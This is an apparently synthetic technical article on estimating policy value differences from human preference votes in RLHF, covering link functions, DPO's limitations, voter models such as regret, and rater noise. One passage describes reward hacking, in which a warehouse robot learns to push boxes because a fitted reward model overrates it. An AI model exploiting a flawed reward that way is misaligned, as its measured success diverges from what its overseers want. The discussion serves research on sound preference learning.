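# Estimating value differences from human preference comparisons to improve a policy

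## What is estimated, and why from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward, but people can say which of two records of behaviour they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these preferences in place of the reward. The usual method is to fit a reward model, a function that predicts a reward for any behaviour, to the preferences and then train the agent on its predictions. A smaller line of work does without the reward model. It uses the preferences to estimate how much better one option is than another close to it, and shifts the agent's behaviour towards the better one.

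### A robot with two steps to take

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. An episode here lasts a fixed number of steps, H.

For example, a warehouse robot acts for two steps (H = 2). It starts at a junction, where it can drive through a narrow aisle (reward 1, because the aisle is quick) or around the perimeter (reward 0.6). The perimeter always leads to the loading dock. The aisle leads to the dock half the time and to a blocked passage the other half. At the dock, any action in the second step earns 1. At the blocked passage, the robot can wait, which earns 0.8, or push the boxes aside, which earns 0.

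A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot's policy picks the aisle with probability 1/2 and, when blocked, waits with probability 1/2. Four trajectories (whole episodes of states and actions) are then possible, each with its return, the total reward:

| Trajectory | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| aisle, dock | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| aisle, blocked, wait | 0.125 | 1.8 |
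| aisle, blocked, push | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| perimeter, dock | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The value of a policy is its expected return, here 1.65. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of the other two quantities. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is the action value minus the value of the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). At the junction, the aisle has action value 1.7 and the perimeter 1.6, so their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05.

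### Two local value differences

The difference in value between two actions in the same state, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), is one quantity worth estimating. It equals the difference between their advantages, because V(s) cancels. For the robot, it is 0.1 in favour of the aisle.

The aisle's value depends on what the robot does afterwards. If the robot always pushed when blocked, the aisle would be worth only 1.5 and the perimeter would be the better choice; if it always waited, the aisle would be worth 1.9. Comparing two actions therefore requires following both with the same policy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this by working backwards from the last step. In each state, the algorithm tries two actions, follows each with the policy it has already chosen for the remaining steps, and submits the two resulting records for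 comparison. Any systematic preference between the records then comes from the first action.

This requires the agent to come back to the same state again and again, which is hopeless when states are continuous. The alternative is to compare whole policies. Let the policy have adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Pick a random direction v, move the parameters a short distance μ along it, and ask for the difference

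V(π_{θ+μv}) − V(π_θ).

The robot's policy has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. It takes the aisle with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ₁)) and waits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ₂)). At θ = (0, 0) this is the policy above. Adding μv to θ, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and μ = 0.5, gives an altered robot that takes the aisle 57.4 percent of the time, waits 59.9 percent of the time, and has value 1.680. The difference in value between the two policies is 0.030. For small μ, this difference is roughly μ times the slope of the value in the direction v, so enough such differences in enough directions give an estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in which to change θ to increase the value.

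### How a return gap becomes a vote

Nobody observes either difference. A person sees two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₀, and casts a vote. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, the central paper on the perturbation approach, model the vote as a biased coin:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)),

where r is the return and σ is the link function, which turns a return gap into a probability. They require σ to increase strictly and to equal 1/2 at zero. The return itself can be any number between 0 and H that depends on the trajectory; it need not be a sum of step rewards. Whether people really respond to returns when they compare behaviour is a separate and contested matter.

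The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap in return between two runs into a preference probability using the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the robot's quick run through the aisle has return 2.0 and a perimeter run has return 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and people prefer the aisle run with probability 0.599. If the robot takes the aisle and pushes, the gap is −0.6 and the probability falls to 0.354. The probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead and gives 0.655 for the gap of 0.4.

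The Bradley–Terry and probit models both come from the random utility model, which dates to Thurstone's work in the 1920s. Each item has a utility that everyone shares, plus a private part that varies at random from person to person, and each person picks the item with the larger total. Most people prefer the item with the higher shared utility, and the size of that majority depends on the distribution of the private parts. If the private parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape that arises in the statistics of extremes), their differences follow the logistic curve, which gives Bradley–Terry. Normal private parts give probit. Zhang and Ying also mention linear, Weibull, Cauchy and complementary log-log links, and judge Bradley–Terry and probit often the most accurate when the utilities are close. Two policies can be close in value even when the trajectories being compared are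 not. The robot and its altered copy differ in value by 0.03, but a single pair of their trajectories can differ by 1.0.

### Differences, never levels

Adding 10 to every return in the robot's table changes none of the differences between returns, so every vote keeps its probability and the increase cannot be detected from any number of votes. Economists who study choices have long worked with this limit. *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Bunch, 1991) starts from the fact that observed choices inform only about utility differences, and that their scale cannot be determined either. Xu and colleagues point out that this matters for reinforcement learning, because classic methods such as Q-learning build estimates of action values from observed rewards, and votes alone give no unbiased estimate of an action value. Value differences can still be estimated, and they are enough to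 improve a policy.

The size of an estimated return gap depends on the assumed link function. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, a later paper on unknown link functions, write the Bradley–Terry model with an explicit constant γ for the voter's expertise, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−γx)). If 60 percent of votes favour one trajectory, the return gap is 0.405 with γ = 1, 0.203 with γ = 2 (a more expert voter), and 0.253 under the probit model. We cannot tell from the votes which γ is right, since doubling all returns and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. A value difference estimated from votes is therefore measured in units of the voters' noise. A wrong γ does little harm to a policy update, because it multiplies every estimated difference by the same factor and so changes only the length of the step. A link function of the wrong shape does more harm, because it distorts large and small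 gaps unequally.

The rule about levels has an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people could compare trajectory fragments of every kind, including a single step against an empty fragment, their comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. An empty fragment has return zero, so it serves as a fixed reference. Comparisons of whole episodes have no such reference. Among other things, they leave undetermined any bonus that is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. If the bonus is equal across starting states, it shifts all returns by the same constant and leaves value differences unchanged.

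These results depend heavily on noise in the votes. If voters never erred, a vote would show only which return is larger, but when the noise has a known form, the frequency of disagreement also shows how much larger it is. Xu and colleagues give an example in which noise changes which policy wins. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another earns 0.01 every time. The risky policy has ten times the value, yet a perfect judge comparing single trajectories prefers it only one time in ten. They also show that with perfect judges, three policies can beat each other in a circle, so that no policy is best by majority. With Bradley–Terry noise on the returns in the two-policy example, the risky policy wins about 52 percent of votes, because it gets 73 percent when it earns 1 and almost half when it earns nothing. Converting the vote share for each pair of trajectories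 back into a difference in return before averaging recovers the true difference in value, 0.09.

### Why not fit a reward model

The standard method looks for the reward function that makes all the votes on all pairs most probable, then trains the policy on that function, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). If the fit were perfect everywhere, local estimates would add little.

Zhang and Ying list four practical problems with learning a reward model from votes. The votes cover only the behaviour that an earlier policy produced, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. The model can overfit a limited set of votes. Nobody can check it against the true reward, because the votes were collected for lack of one. Many reward functions explain the same votes, and some of these functions make it hard to learn a good policy.

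The robot example shows how coverage and exploitation combine. Suppose people voted only on runs in which the robot waited at the blockage. The fitted reward function still returns a number for pushing. If that number is 1.2, training will make the robot push the boxes every time, and the real value of the aisle will drop from 1.7 to 1.5 while the predicted return climbs. This is reward hacking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) lists mitigating it among the engineering burdens of the two-stage method. A local estimate always uses trajectories from the current policy and a close neighbour, so voters see the scattered boxes as soon as a neighbour pushes more often. Refitting the reward model on new votes during training also partly fixes the problem, so the two methods differ most when the reward model stays fixed.

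### Why not direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, also dispenses with a separate reward model, and its simplicity has made it popular for language models. It starts from a modified goal: maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref. For a one-step problem, where x is the prompt and a the whole response, the best policy has a closed form:

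π⋆(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a normalising constant. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log[π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their returns. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the policy's own probabilities, which ordinary supervised training on the votes can fit.

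*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends the derivation to many steps for text generation, where each token is an action and the next state is the text so far with that token appended. The return of a response becomes the optimal value of the starting state plus a sum of log-ratios, one per token. The starting value cancels as Z(x) did.

Chance in the transitions breaks this. In any MDP a return splits exactly into the starting value, the advantages of the actions taken, and the luck of the transitions. After entering the aisle the robot can expect 0.7 from its second step, the average of 1 at the dock and 0.4 at the blockage. Its quick run through the aisle therefore has return

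2.0 = 1.65 (starting value) + 0.05 (advantage of the aisle) + 0.30 (luck),

and the run in which it meets the blockage and waits has

1.8 = 1.65 + 0.05 − 0.30 (bad luck) + 0.40 (advantage of waiting).

DPO's log-ratios correspond to the advantages of the best policy under the modified goal, but DPO has no term for luck. When transitions are deterministic, the luck terms are zero and the derivation holds. Otherwise, they differ between the two trajectories and do not cancel, so the loss credits the actions for a lucky outcome. A local value estimate averages over many trajectory pairs, and because luck has mean zero, the luck tends to average out. The exact fix within the DPO family is to change the assumption about voters. Rafailov and colleagues point to Contrastive Preference Learning, which covers general MDPs by assuming that people judge regret instead of return.

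Language models generate text deterministically in this sense, so the objection from chance does not apply to their most common use, but another objection does. The closed form assumes a policy that can take any probabilities, and a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses of reward 2, 3 and 1, and a one-parameter policy that assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, where the policy starts, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the votes compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ to fit them, which lowers the probability of the best response. At θ = 0.5 the average reward is 1.88. This happens even with unlimited, perfectly clean votes. The slope of the true average reward at θ = 0 is −1/3, so a correct local estimate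 would lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss.

Other analyses also find sensitivity to which pairs people compared. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds that the guarantee for DPO requires votes that cover all policies in the class, while a two-stage method that accounts for uncertainty in its estimates needs votes that cover only a single good policy.

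### What the local estimate gives up

A vote on two trajectories remains valid after the policy changes, so it can still be used to train a reward model. That model can then score millions of new trajectories without more human queries. By contrast, the difference V(π_{θ+μv}) − V(π_θ) applies to one pair of policies, and both are out of date after the update. Zhang and Ying say the main practical limit of their method is the large number of new human queries it needs. They suggest replacing people with AI judges or using momentum to carry over information from earlier updates, but they do not test either.

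Local information also leads only to a stationary policy, one at which the gradient nearly vanishes, and a better policy may exist elsewhere. "Local" refers to the policy's parameters, and closeness in parameters does not guarantee similar behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, warned that a small change in a neural network's weights can alter a robot's behaviour by an arbitrary amount. For example, a slight tendency to turn left instead of right at an obstacle may send the robot somewhere else entirely. The convergence proofs for perturbation methods exclude such cases by assuming that the gradient of the value changes gradually with θ. That assumption seems fair for the two-parameter robot above, but much less certain for a large network in a physical environment.

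### Origins

Learning from duels took its present form in 2009, when Yue and Joachims framed search engine tuning as a "dueling bandits" problem. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a learner that has a fixed set of options, repeatedly picks two, and observes only which one wins. This is preference-based reinforcement learning with a single state, and research on it continues, for example in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026). Between 2011 and 2014, several groups applied preferences to sequential tasks. Some ranked the actions available in a state by running the current policy onwards from each. Akrour and colleagues ranked demonstrations of whole policies, fitted a return function to the rankings, and reached competent policies on two small simulated tasks with a couple of dozen rankings.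 These methods had no proven bounds on the number of comparisons they need. Xu and colleagues proved the first such bounds in 2020, for problems with finitely many states and actions, by solving a dueling bandit in every state. In 2024, Zhang and Ying extended provable guarantees to parameterised policies and continuous states, assuming a known link function. Their *Sign-SZPO* paper removed that assumption a year later by estimating only the sign of the value difference.

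## What people judge when they compare two segments

Zhang and Ying's vote model assumes that people respond to the total reward of a whole trajectory. But in many studies, people see only a segment, a consecutive part of a trajectory that may be as short as three steps. A segment usually ends before its actions have had their full effect. Voters may just add up the rewards in the segment, or they may also consider where the agent ended up and what will probably happen next. Two people who want the same thing from the agent may therefore vote differently, and the value difference we estimate from their votes depends on how we assume they judged the segments.

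### Reward collected or decisions made

The partial-return model assumes that voters add up the rewards inside each segment. For two segments ξ₁ and ξ₂ of equal length,

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ(Σr(ξ₁) − Σr(ξ₂)),

where Σr(ξ) is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Most work on learning from segments uses this model with the logistic curve for σ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that it describes people poorly and proposed regret instead. The regret of a segment measures how far its actions fell short of the best ones available:

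regret(ξ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁)).

Here V\* and Q\* are the state value and action value when the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. Each term is the negative of the action's advantage under that best policy, so a flawless segment has regret 0 and every mistake adds to it. If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the states in between cancel and leave

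regret(ξ) = V\*(first state) − [Σr(ξ) + V\*(last state)].

Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two segments of two steps both start five steps away. In the first, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away; in the second, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps away. Both segments have a reward sum of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98 percent of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a pair for which the partial-return model favours the wrong segment. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes the same wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward sum, but the first car's crash would happen after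 its segment ends, so the first car has the higher sum.

### The future the voter has in mind

In a random environment, a voter who looks ahead still has to decide whether to count luck. Regret excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from the change in expected return, Σr(ξ) + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state), which counts the win. Both quantities assume that the voter knows how the best policy would continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. Their "bootstrapped return" is Σr(ξ) + V(last state), where V is the future reward the voter expects, rightly or wrongly. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, base this expectation on the policy being shown, arguing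 that a voter may not know what the best policy would do but can extrapolate from the behaviour they see.

In the warehouse robot example, the blocked passage is worth 0.8 with the best behaviour but only 0.4 under the current policy, while the dock is worth 1 either way. The table gives the predicted votes for segments that show only the first step.

| What voters respond to | Aisle to dock preferred to aisle to blockage | Aisle to blockage preferred to perimeter to dock |
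|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| Regret | 0.500 | 0.574 |
| Change in expected return | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Reward plus future under the current policy | 0.646 | 0.450 |

Both segments in the first comparison earn a reward of 1 and come from the same decision, so only voters who take the last state into account see a difference. In the second comparison, the majority changes sides because the blockage is acceptable if the robot will wait but bad if it may push.

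When luck is averaged out, the voters in the last row report a gap of 0.1 between the aisle and the perimeter, which is the local value difference under the current policy. Regret voters report a gap of 0.3, which is the difference under the best policy.

For whole episodes, the choice between return and regret matters much less. Because luck averages to zero, a policy's average regret is the best achievable value minus the policy's value, which for the robot is 1.9 − 1.65 = 0.25. When we compare two policies with the same starting states, the 1.9 cancels, so their average regrets differ by exactly as much as their values do. An estimator that converts each pair's vote share into a gap and then averages the gaps will therefore get the right answer whether voters judge by return or by regret.

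### Votes in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick; a coin adds $1, and a roadblock subtracts $1; reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. The instructions gave these amounts, so the researchers knew the true reward. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Of 143 people, the researchers dropped 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 votes.

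On votes held out from fitting, the average log loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the models gave the actual vote a probability of about 0.54 and 0.56 respectively, on geometric average. Neither model did much better than chance, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many pairs on which the models disagree, and the votes on these are hard to predict. Among pairs with the same difference in reward sum, votes still correlated with the change in state value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

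A third model, with a free weight on each of the three components of regret, did better than both (0.548). With the weight on the reward sum set to 1, the weight was 0.94 on the value of the last state and −0.53 on the value of the first. Regret would require weights of 1 and −1, and partial return would require 0 and 0. So people counted the value of the last state almost in full, but gave the value of the first state only about half the weight that regret requires.

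I find the evidence against pure partial return convincing for this game, but it doesn't show which forward-looking model is right. Nothing in the game was random, so regret and change in expected return were equal, and the participants had been taught enough to form a reasonable idea of good play.

### Feedback that depends on earlier behaviour

An older experiment suggests that people also judge an action against what they have come to expect from the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two episodes, the dog's scripted behaviour was bad (it walked through the green), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest route that avoided green), depending on the group. In the third episode,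 every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and the relevant ratings are for the first step of the third episode, which was identical for everyone.

People who had seen the bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy, and they built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. The fit is only partial, because the alright dog was repeating its usual detour, which has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average. Only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two.

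These were ratings of single steps, not comparisons. If a voter compares two actions in the same state and judges both against the same expectation, the expectation cancels, leaving the local value difference. However, a reward model reuses votes from earlier in training. If people judged those segments by the standard of a less skilled agent, those votes don't mean the same thing as new ones.

### What a wrong assumption estimates

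*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people vote by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" approximates the optimal advantage. A perfect approximation would be nearly harmless, because the best action in each state would have reward 0 and every other action less, so the policy that collects the most of this reward would be the optimal policy. The paper offers this as a reason why algorithms that assume partial return work as well as they do. Errors in the fit can still lead to a bad policy, for example by giving a loop of actions a positive total reward, so that the agent keeps repeating it.

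Local comparisons of actions have a different problem. For a robot that always pushes when blocked, the perimeter is the better choice. Regret voters still prefer the aisle by 0.3, because the aisle is better for a robot that behaves well afterwards. An update that follows their votes makes the robot worse until it also learns to wait.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about people whose votes take future reward into account. They assume that reward depends on the state, that each comparison is between two single transitions out of the same state, and that there are unlimited votes based on bootstrapped return. If the comparisons link all the states, a learner that assumes the votes reflect partial return recovers V plus a constant instead of the reward. This happens because the first state's reward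 is the same for both transitions and cancels, so each vote depends only on the values of the two next states.

Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, which it leaves with probability ε per step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, repeatedly passing through the stepping stone to the goal earns 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. If we set the waiting state's value to 0, the stepping stone's value is 16.8 and the goal's is 18.9. If a learner mistakes these values for rewards, staying on the stepping stone forever appears to earn 16.8 per step, while the full round appears to earn only 2.1. The learner therefore stays on the stepping stone and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

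The two papers disagree less than it seems, because regret and bootstrapped return predict identical votes when segments share a starting state and nothing is random. Their results differ because a fitted advantage function rewards a good move once, while a fitted reward on states rewards the agent for as long as it stays somewhere promising. In the three-state example, staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of −2.1. An estimator that never fits a reward function avoids this problem, but it can still count the same reward more than once. If it cuts a trajectory into five segments and adds up the judged gaps as if they were rewards, a reward in the last segment may count five times, once where it occurs and once in each of the four earlier expectations.

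Even when voters do follow partial return, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change their votes if the segments are equally long. In a task that ends at a goal, though, that constant can reverse the best behaviour. An agent that receives −1 per step should reach the goal quickly, while one that receives +1 per step should never reach it. In the delivery game, reward functions fitted to the first batch of votes under the partial-return model produced policies worse than random movement. Knox and colleagues then collected extra pairs to fix this, including some in which one segment ended early. The problem does not arise when episodes have a fixed number of steps.

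### Teaching people to follow the model

Researchers can also try to get people to judge segments the way a preference model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways in the delivery game, each with randomly assigned groups. They displayed each segment's partial return (the sum of its rewards) or regret without telling people to use it, taught people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

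| Method | Target | People (treated / control) | Did votes move towards the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
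| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |

Showing people the number requires knowing the reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all. Training people is practical, but regret is tiring to calculate, and those who had to apply the method to a new game reported more trouble concentrating. Even so, in the new game, the untrained control group's preferences fit the regret model better than the preferences of the group trained in partial return fit the partial return model. In a version with tunnels that moved the van at random, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer people towards change in expected return, but preferences shifted significantly towards regret.

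The significance tests compare votes, so with nine or ten people in a group, a few unusual individuals could account for part of an effect. Better conformity did not guarantee better policies. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their votes led to worse policies than the control group's did, which the researchers attribute to the missing information about constants. Rewording the question looks like the most useful option for a local estimate because it takes no extra rater time, but the tunnel result is a good reason to test a wording before relying on it.

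### How long a segment, and from where

A vote carries at most one bit of information. Someone who watches 1,000 steps can supply up to one bit by comparing two 500-step trajectories, or up to 50 bits by comparing 50 pairs of ten-step segments. But with shorter segments, the voter must guess more of what happens after the segment ends.

Assmus and colleagues, whose algorithm SP3O uses segments, put this trade-off into a formula. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, with γ below 1. The voter's guess about the future at the end of a segment may be wrong by up to ν, and the voters watch N steps in total. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average value of the segments (reward plus expected future) is at most

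(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

The first term grows with the segment length L, because the same viewing time yields fewer segments. The second shrinks, because the guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. For γ = 0.9, N = 10,000, ν = 2 and δ = 0.05:

| Segment length | Too few segments | Wrong guess about the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
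| 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.01 | 1.37 |

The best length here is about 23 steps, or about 31 with four times the viewing budget. Simulated votes on a running robot showed the same tendency. The formula is optimistic in that it treats the perceived returns as known and leaves out noise in the votes. It also measures effort only in steps watched, although ten unrelated clips may well tire a person more than one continuous record of the same total length.

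People comparing whole trajectories don't have to guess what happens next, which is why the perturbation methods started with them. Tasks that never end have to be cut off at some point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, stopping after 500 steps leaves out at most 0.66 of a possible discounted return of 100. In a network of many agents, nobody could watch the whole network, so Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show the voter a fixed number of steps of only one agent and its near neighbours.

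The starting state matters because people correct for only half of its effect. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step, and two flawless segments differ only in that one starts and ends two steps nearer the goal. Both have zero regret. With the raw weights fitted to the delivery votes (−0.18 for the first state and 0.32 for the last), the segment with the head start scores 0.28 higher and wins 57 percent of the votes. Starting both segments in the same state removes this error, but it requires returning the agent to that state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible for a physical robot. If the starting states must differ, drawing both from the same distribution turns the head start into noise that averages out. The head start becomes a bias when one policy's segments systematically start in better places.

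### Raters of unequal sharpness

People judge the same behaviour differently, although the discussion so far has treated voters as interchangeable. In the dog experiment, people within each group had seen the same earlier behaviour and rated the same step, yet the standard deviation of their ratings was between 21 and 25 on a scale 100 points wide. In the delivery game, 35 of the 85 people who passed the comprehension test voted at least once for running into a sheep.

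Raw agreement between two voters is hard to interpret because the logistic model predicts frequent disagreement. At a return gap of 1, each voter picks the better segment with probability 0.73, so two such voters agree only 61 percent of the time. At a gap of 3, they agree 91 percent of the time. The delivery votes cannot give a reliable agreement rate for people, because more than half of the 1,245 distinct pairs received only one vote.

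Pooling votes from careful and careless raters distorts the estimated value differences. Suppose all raters agree about the returns, but at a gap of x, half favour the better segment with probability σ(0.5x) and half with probability σ(2x), where σ is the logistic function. At a true gap of 1, these probabilities are 0.622 and 0.881. The pooled share is 0.752, and applying the inverse logistic function gives an estimated gap of 1.11. At a true gap of 3, the probabilities are 0.818 and 0.998, the pooled share is 0.908, and the estimate is 2.28. The estimate only about doubles when the true gap triples. More votes do not remove this distortion, because the average of two logistic curves with different slopes is not a logistic curve.

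This can reverse a policy update. If an altered policy wins by 3 in three out of ten pairs and loses by 1 in the other seven, its true advantage is (9 − 7)/10 = +0.2 per pair. The pooled votes give an estimate of (3 × 2.28 − 7 × 1.11)/10 = −0.09, so the agent moves away from the better policy. The distortion is greatest for rare large gains and rare disasters. If the records show who cast each vote and each rater has voted often enough, fitting a separate sharpness for each rater can remove most of the distortion.

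### Circles and the order of presentation

Unequal sharpness never creates a cycle of preferences, because every rater still leans towards the segment with the higher return. It does show up in comparisons of three segments. Under a single logistic curve the log-odds add up, so the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With the mixed raters above, true gaps of 1 and 2 are estimated as 1.11 and 1.79, which add up to 2.89, but comparing A with C directly gives 2.28. Collecting votes on a few such triples is an easy way to check the link function.

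Preferences can form a circle when people want different things. Suppose three raters compare three records of the warehouse robot, and they care most about speed, tidiness and noise respectively. The first ranks the records A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, as B does C and C does A. If a large crowd splits in the same way, each result implies a gap of 0.69. The gaps around the circle should sum to zero for any set of returns, but these sum to 2.08. The circles that Xu and colleagues found with perfect judges came from chance in the outcomes, and converting vote shares before averaging removed them. That doesn't work here, because no single return function explains the votes. Someone has to decide how much each rater's wishes should count. A related complication, mentioned by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, is that annotators who believe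 their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they favour.

The order of presentation can also bias votes, and this matters especially for local comparisons because the differences they measure are so small. Suppose people choose the left-hand record 52.5 percent of the time when the two are equally good. This corresponds to an apparent value gap of 0.10 in favour of the left. The robot and its altered copy differ in value by only 0.03, so if the altered policy always appears on the left, the bias is more than three times the true difference. Knox and colleagues added each vote to their training data a second time with the two segments swapped. This keeps the fitted model from favouring a side, but it cannot correct a vote that was already biased. Assigning the sides at random for every voter removes the bias on average and takes no extra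 effort.

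## Turning votes into a value difference when the link function is known

Suppose that voters respond to the returns of whole trajectories and that we know the link function σ. We can then apply its inverse to convert a vote share into a return gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inverse is the log-odds, σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If 73 percent of voters prefer one trajectory, its return is higher than the other's by log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99. Zhang and Ying estimate the value difference between two policies by averaging these gaps over many pairs of trajectories.

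Assuming that σ is known is a strong assumption, and Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, consider it too strong in general. They note that for small gaps, knowing the slope of σ at zero is enough. Under Bradley–Terry that slope is 1/4, so the gap is roughly 4(p − 1/2). For 60 percent of votes this gives 0.40, close to the exact 0.41, but for 88 percent it gives 1.52 instead of 1.99. The errors discussed below arise even when the assumed σ is correct.

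### The five steps

To compare the current policy π_θ with its altered copy π_{θ+μv}, Zhang and Ying do the following:

1. Run both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories, one from each policy.
2. Show each pair to M people and record the fraction who prefer the altered policy's trajectory.
3. Trim the fraction: raise it to a small constant Δ if it is lower, and reduce it to 1 − Δ if it is higher. Call the result pₙ.
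4. Apply the inverse link to get the pair's estimated return gap, σ⁻¹(pₙ).
5. Average the N gaps:

V(π_{θ+μv}) − V(π_θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ σ⁻¹(pₙ).

The method needs several votes per pair because one vote shows only which option the voter preferred. With M = 1, every vote fraction is 0 or 1, so after trimming, the estimated gaps all have the same size and the estimator only counts wins.

Trimming is needed because the log-odds are infinite when all M people agree, and a single such pair would make the average infinite. In the theory, Δ is the smaller of σ(−H) and 1 − σ(H). Since returns lie between 0 and H, every true preference probability lies between Δ and 1 − Δ, so trimming can only move a vote fraction closer to the true probability.

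The average over pairs deals with luck, because the expected return gap of a pair is exactly the value difference between the policies.

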